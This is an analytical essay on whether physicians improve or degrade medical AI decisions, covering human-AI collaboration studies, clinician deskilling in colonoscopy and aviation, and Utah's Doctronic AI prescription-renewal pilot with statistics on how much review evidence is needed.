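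*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) presents the argument that doctors who correct AI will increasingly make care worse. The argument rests on evidence that AI already matches or beats doctors at certain clinical tasks, and on the claim that when AI is consistently better than people, it also does better alone than with people correcting it. The article gives two reasons for this. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, which appears in about 75% of studies of the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is that doctors may lose skills by relying on AI. The article also cites chess, where the best teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, but no longer did by 2017.

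Emanuel told Southwick in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. The break-even condition supports this, since a doctor who caught half of such a system's mistakes would have to spoil fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct outputs to improve the result. But the diagnostic systems in the essay are far less than 99.9% accurate. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, so a reviewer would help if they were more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Doctors might not manage even that on these cases, since 20 internists who attempted 302 of them without AI put the right diagnosis first only 15.9% of the time.

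Two of the authors would gain commercially if insurers and regulators accepted care without doctors. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Other researchers produced most of the data, so this doesn't discredit the figures, but it is a reason to check how the authors chose them. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the authors dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet one of their most striking results comes from GPT-4, which is also outdated.

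Much of their evidence compares AI with doctors who had no AI. In 159 simulated consultations, for instance, Google's AMIE recommended appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These results help show whether AI is better than an unaided doctor, but not whether a doctor who checks the AI's work would improve or worsen the result. Answering that requires comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

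### Pooled experiments

The essay's main evidence of this kind is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. To combine tasks scored in different ways, it expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

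The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

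This supports the essay's claim only when a person receives the AI's output and then makes the final decision, as happened in more than 95% of cases. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of the AI was conventional software that classified or predicted things, not language models.

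A later review suggests that the age of the technology doesn't explain the loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

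The essay also cites *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, especially that of junior staff, but the teams rarely did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The essay quotes the finding that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This suggests that the clinician added nothing to accuracy, but it doesn't establish the essay's prediction that the clinician makes the result worse.

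Far fewer studies of language models in medicine can be pooled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, and only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. Together these two suggested that clinicians with AI were 1.6 times as likely to be right as clinicians alone, but the plausible range, from 0.08 to 33 times, is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. In two other studies, AI raised scores for diagnosis and treatment by 4.9 points. Clinicians with AI did better than AI alone in some, but not all, of the studies that tested both.

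### The trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the essay's GPT-4 result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to ordinary references. As in Qazi's trial, blinded graders gave points for evidence and next steps as well as the diagnosis. The median scores, which Sánchez cites, were 76% with GPT-4, 74% without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

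The 16-point gap is hard to interpret. It is based on three runs of GPT-4 on the same six cases, and the plausible range for its lead over physicians without AI was 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's instructions but gave the physicians no training in prompting it, and nine of the 25 physicians with access had used such a model at most once before. A grading scheme that rewards listed evidence may also favour a model that writes full answers over a doctor in a hurry. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to argue for diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts.

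A companion trial found no such gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 physicians what to do next for patients in five cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than those without it. Graders gave points for good answers but didn't deduct any for bad ones, so the trial couldn't detect harmful suggestions from either doctors or GPT-4.

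GPT-4 helped with treatment but not with diagnosis, possibly because treatment questions have many acceptable answers, so a doctor can add the model's suggestions without giving up their own. To accept the model's diagnosis, a doctor often has to admit that their own was wrong.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working would close the gap. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they ran a trial with 70 physicians, using the same six cases and scoring as the diagnosis trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, then compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion first, while others wrote down their own before asking for it.

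| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the measure |

Physicians did better with the AI than without it, in both ways of using it, and neither way was significantly worse than the AI alone. But with only 30 answers from the AI alone, the trial could have missed a difference of several points. The physicians were more used to chatbots than those in the earlier trial, which may account for some of their improvement. The trial gives no evidence that the physicians improved the AI's answers.

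Seeing the AI's opinion first gave physicians a larger advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. When the AI's opinion came second, it raised the score on these parts in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. But in this arrangement physicians pasted their own answers into the chat, and the AI tended to repeat them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats a doctor's answer can't catch the errors in it, so a hospital that wants an independent check should have the AI analyse the case before it receives that answer.

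### Replies to the essay

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that doctors must stay in the loop. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people wouldn't, but their answer reflects trust rather than accuracy. Doctors don't always handle chest pain well. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. Only 12% at first chose the recommended response, full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their accuracy across all four questions about the case rose from 47% to 65% with the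 male actor and from 63% to 80% with the female actor. One case can't show how doctors perform in general, but it shows that algorithm aversion doesn't always stop them from taking good advice.

The cardiologist Eric Topol said that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies didn't involve real medical care. The essay accepts much of this criticism and attributes the shortage of real-world trials partly to rules about liability and payment. It cites one trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting a dose against repeated glucose readings is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

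Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that even real-world studies can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. Hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care and have learned that patients don't always benefit. He cites the Kenyan trial in which an AI tool improved clinicians' records but not the rate of treatment failure. This is a strong reason to measure patient outcomes before deciding to remove doctors, and an equally strong reason to do so before deciding to keep them, because the trial tested clinicians who used AI, not AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

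Another limitation of written cases is that the doctor and the AI read the same text, just as a chess player and a computer see the same board. A reviewer can therefore contribute only better reasoning. The comparison with chess is weaker in a clinic, where a doctor may notice that a patient is confused or struggling for breath and can correct the AI with facts it never received. A doctor who approves outputs remotely from a list has no such advantage and may resemble the chess player more closely.

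Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of human review mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a reviewer who used the AI's advice perfectly could never do worse than the AI, because they could accept its answer whenever they had nothing to add. But people tend to count shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor who suspects an infection because of a blood test may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though it is based on the same test. In the model, if AI keeps improving while people's use of it does not, AI alone eventually does better than a person using AI. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the sooner that happens. This agrees with the essay's prediction, but only if training and better procedures don't help people use AI more effectively.

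### Other ways to combine people and AI

A person and the AI can judge each case independently, instead of the person deciding whether to accept the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues tested this method on their ten datasets by combining answers that people had given without AI.

In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.5 percentage points on average. When a person had disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, people who had received advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person chose it 71% of the time. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, doing so 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had received advice. Since the AI was usually right, the gain outweighed the loss. But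 the averages imply that the method did only about as well as the AI alone, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. An organisation that cared only about accuracy and cost would have little reason to use it unless its own people knew something that the AI didn't.

Larger groups of people and models may do better. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes a 2025 study in which Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined the diagnoses of physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or models alone. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this was because people and models made different kinds of errors. This is an exception to the pattern the essay describes, but few clinics could ask several doctors and five models about every patient.

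Reviewing only the cases where the AI is unsure takes less work than reviewing everything, and can leave fewer mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, 320 of them among the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence. A reviewer who corrects 45% of mistakes and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs would, by checking everything, correct 225 mistakes and introduce 475, raising the total to 750. If the same reviewer checked only the 1,000 uncertain outputs, they would correct 144 mistakes and introduce 34, lowering the total to 390. This optimistically assumes that the reviewer does equally well on difficult cases, but people often find the same cases hard as the AI does.

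The result also depends on what the reviewer sees. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but made no clear difference where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar test with an AI fact-checker. When people saw its evidence but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims it had judged correctly and did not fall on claims it had misjudged. Showing reviewers the evidence without the verdict may let them benefit from the AI's work without adopting its mistakes. But this can help only with cases that reach a reviewer. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the 180 mistakes the AI made confidently would take effect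 unchecked.

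## Do people lose the skill to check or replace the machine?

Studies of airline pilots show that people lose skills they stop practising, but there is only weak evidence that experienced doctors have lost skills by using AI. A widely reported Polish study suggested that they had, but later studies in Norway and Japan found no decline. There is better evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them, though most of it comes from school students and programmers.

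### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed factories and power plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare emergencies. Running the plant every day used to give operators practice for those emergencies, but automation takes that practice away.

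An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, overcorrects and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time for that. A takeover also requires more skill than average, because it usually happens when something unusual has gone on in the plant.

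Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained from years of manual work, and that their successors won't have those skills.

Part of the argument is weaker in medicine than in chemical plants, where operators can't put off a decision. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can usually put it aside and ask a colleague.

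### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Autopilots do most airline flying. To test how well pilots manage without them, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience.

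Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Doctors and clerks who check AI output mainly do mental tasks of this kind.

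The best-known accident of this kind happened in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the plane into a stall that killed all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so they may have lacked the skill from the start.

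### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was switched on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

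| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, though by very different amounts.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed besides AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not change the result, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third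 of patients.

The colonoscopies done with AI in the same busy months also had a detection rate below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Workload or healthier patients may have lowered detection in general, with the AI making up about half of the loss. Alternatively, the doctors may have become worse at searching, and the AI only partly compensated. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so *Brainrot* (2026) goes too far in treating it as proof that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability.

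*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But a less careful search would probably miss small growths first, and the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half in advanced ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London asks whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had just changed their habits. An eye-tracking study by Joel Troya and colleagues (2022) fits a change of habit, since doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less without them, but could presumably relearn to search carefully quite quickly.

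### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
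|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved, but the three with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of their group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the gain nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors' part of the study lasted about two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

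Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade after the AI is removed. That would not help much in an outage, when doctors who used AI the day before have to work without it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that after a Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas even improved. Here too, three years of practice may have masked some loss of skill.

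Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials had exaggerated AI's benefit, because using AI had made doctors worse at the unassisted colonoscopies used for comparison. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided this problem by comparing American veterans' hospitals that received AI with those that had not yet received it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. So AI probably helps overall, but the study doesn't show how well the doctors who had it would have performed without it.

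### Trainees who never learn the skill

All the doctors in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas before they had AI. Doctors who train with AI may never learn to find them without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, the failure to develop an ability because AI does the mental work through which people learn it. The paper distinguishes it from deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had. A deskilled doctor may recover the ability with practice, but a never-skilled doctor would have to learn it for the first time.

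The clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had used AI for 12 problems solved fewer of the next ones without it and gave up on more of them. According to *Brainrot*, Shen and Tamkin found that, among 52 novice software engineers, those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it, a skill they would need to check an AI's code. They also did not finish significantly faster.

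These experiments measured learning over short periods, but a medical residency lasts years. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat summarises a 2026 paper on the subject and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. In the Norwegian trial, which comes closest, inexperienced doctors found more growths while the AI was on but showed no clear sign of having learned from it or been harmed by it. They had all done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so they were not complete beginners.

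AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 radiology residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In a meta-analysis of 12 trials, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures and no different for assessment and diagnosis. But these trials used AI to give learners more practice, and learners get less practice in a hospital that lets AI clear the easy scans.

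Trainees may also be the most likely to depend on AI. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors had stopped using the system. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small.

### Why the skill matters if the AI is better

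A hospital needs people who can do the work when an AI system is unavailable, even if the AI is more accurate. This is a reason to preserve doctors' skills, whereas the JAMA essay on autonomous AI treats the loss of those skills as a reason to rely on doctors less. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers, and it took four months to restore nearly all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at hospitals in many countries on the same day.

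For routine work, occasional outages are a weak argument against AI. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 percentage points while it runs, as the American figures suggest, and that when it is off, doctors' detection rate is 6 points lower than before AI was introduced, as in Poland. AI would then have to be off about 45% of the time before the losses outweighed the gains. The figures come from very different clinics, so this is only a rough guide. Outages matter far more in an emergency department, where patients can't wait and an hour's delay in recognizing a stroke can do great harm.

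People also need the skill for cases the AI passes to them. If software reports all the normal chest X-rays, radiologists see mostly difficult ones and may lose their sense of how much healthy lungs vary. They need the same skill to audit the software, which involves re-reading a sample of the X-rays it cleared and looking for anything it missed.

Experts also set the reference standard for judging the AI. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Experts disagree about borderline cells, so the "right" count depends on trained judgement. If AI takes over routine counting, pathologists may lose the fluency they need to notice its mistakes. And if the next generation of pathologists learns what a plasma cell looks like from the AI, their labels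 will tend to agree with the AI's and make it seem more accurate than it is. Gitau presents no data for this argument, but it applies wherever expert opinion is the only available standard.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Some loss of skill is harmless, such as the decline in long division since the calculator. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider the change unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is missing or misleading.

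For people to lose a skill safely, the work must be able to wait during an outage, or there must be a backup that doesn't share the system's faults. Bainbridge made a similar point about factories, where the simplest response to a failure is to shut the process down if stopping it is cheap. A payroll office can repeat last month's payments and correct them later, and a screening programme can postpone a week's appointments. There must also be a way to discover errors without the lost skill. Underpaid employees will usually complain, but a woman whose mammogram the AI wrongly cleared may not find out for two years. People also must not need the skill for a task they still do. For example, radiologists who audit software that clears normal X-rays need to keep practising how to read those X-rays themselves.

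Calculators meet all these conditions, but AI systems that read scans do not yet. An organisation may therefore be able to let most of its staff lose a skill, as long as enough people keep it to audit the system and handle urgent work.

### Keeping the skill alive

The most common proposal is regular work with the AI switched off. van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, along with measuring performance with and without AI separately, but they don't test it. If the AI is useful, patients treated without it lose that benefit. The American figures imply that if doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000. Regular unaided work may also fail to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, so if they did lose skill, doing nearly half their work unaided did not prevent it.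 Feedback on what they missed might have helped more than extra practice.

Simulation doesn't put patients at risk. Airline pilots go back to the simulator at least once a year, and British mammogram readers already test themselves on sets of difficult cases with known answers. Hospitals have large archives of scans, so they can build such sets at low cost. But test sets contain far more disease than ordinary work, so they don't give readers practice in staying alert for something rare. Bainbridge added that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so operators need practice in general problem-solving as well as fixed responses.

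*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. That would protect their learning, but their patients would go without the AI's help. Changing the tool may protect learning with less loss to patients. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this version largely removed the harm to later performance. Hospitals could try something similar by having the AI withhold its diagnosis until residents have written their own.

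A large organisation could also keep a reserve of staff who still do the work by hand. At the English minimum of 5,000 cases a year each, ten reserve readers would need to read 50,000 women's mammograms, or 2.5% of a programme that screens two million. Ten people could audit the AI and label new test cases, but they could not take over the whole programme during an outage, which would require many more readers or permission to postpone appointments. Offices can run short of people as well as skill, as Michigan's unemployment agency did after the staff cuts that came with MiDAS.

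## What should a system show before it acts without sign-off?

Before an AI system acts without sign-off, there should be good evidence that it seldom makes serious errors on the cases it will decide. Getting that evidence takes thousands of cases, and reviewers who know more about the patient than the system does. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions, and plans to remove doctors' approval in stages. The early results are encouraging but too limited to justify the next stage.

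### How a renewal works in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company so that the state can test a new product. It did so for Doctronic in October 2025. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, describes five steps for a renewal.

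1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a database of prescriptions, for anything more recent.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and recent blood tests.
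4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.
5. The renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. A pharmacist who has doubts can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

A doctor also takes over if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, if the case is complex or outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

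The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the permitted list includes chlorthalidone, a diuretic, even though the memorandum proposes that patients who take it have a recent blood test on file. The memorandum also proposes asking extra questions about bleeding before the AI renews blood thinners, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Utah has since removed one drug, according to the state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne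 Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Under the agreement, doctors check less as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The AI becomes the default in phase two, when patients can collect a drug before any doctor has looked at the case.

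The signed agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients in all. Press reports differ on this number. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews because the permitted drugs fall into at least nine classes. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors may see many of the drugs only once or twice before phase two, and some not at all, even if some patients renew several.

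### The first five months

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

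| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The second review could only raise the AI's score, because nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had approved. If the first doctor missed a problem, the case counted as a success. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not report its size.

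Utah has started an independent evaluation but does not appear to have published any findings. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

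The pilot still seems to be in phase one. In July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). But about a month later Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still reviewing every case, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported the same in October. The agreement's 12-month term ended that month unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows.

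### The state's case and its critics

The state argues that many patients would have a gap in treatment if AI didn't renew their prescriptions. Its memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed, at a cost of $100 billion to $300 billion. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while Doctronic can renew a prescription in minutes for $4.

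Faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects or because they forget. Matt Pavelle, who co-leads Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. At three months, the state had no robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

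A better argument is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. Utah's pharmacists can already use their own records to give emergency refills of drugs that are not controlled substances. According to the memorandum, which has no precise national figures, doctors covering for colleagues also often approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each one. By the memorandum's own account, though, a pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. If somebody measured how often ordinary renewals are wrong, the state would know what error rate the AI has to beat.

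The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who renew without this check may stay on outdated treatment for years. State officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) because a doctor was approving every renewal. This is a good reason to refuse during phase one but not during the later phases.

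The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, focuses on those later phases. It opposes renewals without a doctor until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective, and argues that agreement rates alone can't show this. It wants the AI tested on representative patients to see whether it misses important problems. This objection is harder to answer than the board's because it applies even if doctors renew prescriptions carelessly.

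### What can 250 reviews prove?

Suppose reviewers check n renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A service with that error rate would make 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives the approximate upper limit, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If reviewers do find errors, they need more cases to rule out the same rate.

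| Errors found | Highest plausible rate after 250 cases | After 1,250 cases | Cases needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.50% | 6,300 |

If each patient had one renewal, even phases one and two together could not rule out a rate of 0.1%, and in phase two the patients would already have the drugs. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's, but data from 250 patients would be far too little to show that.

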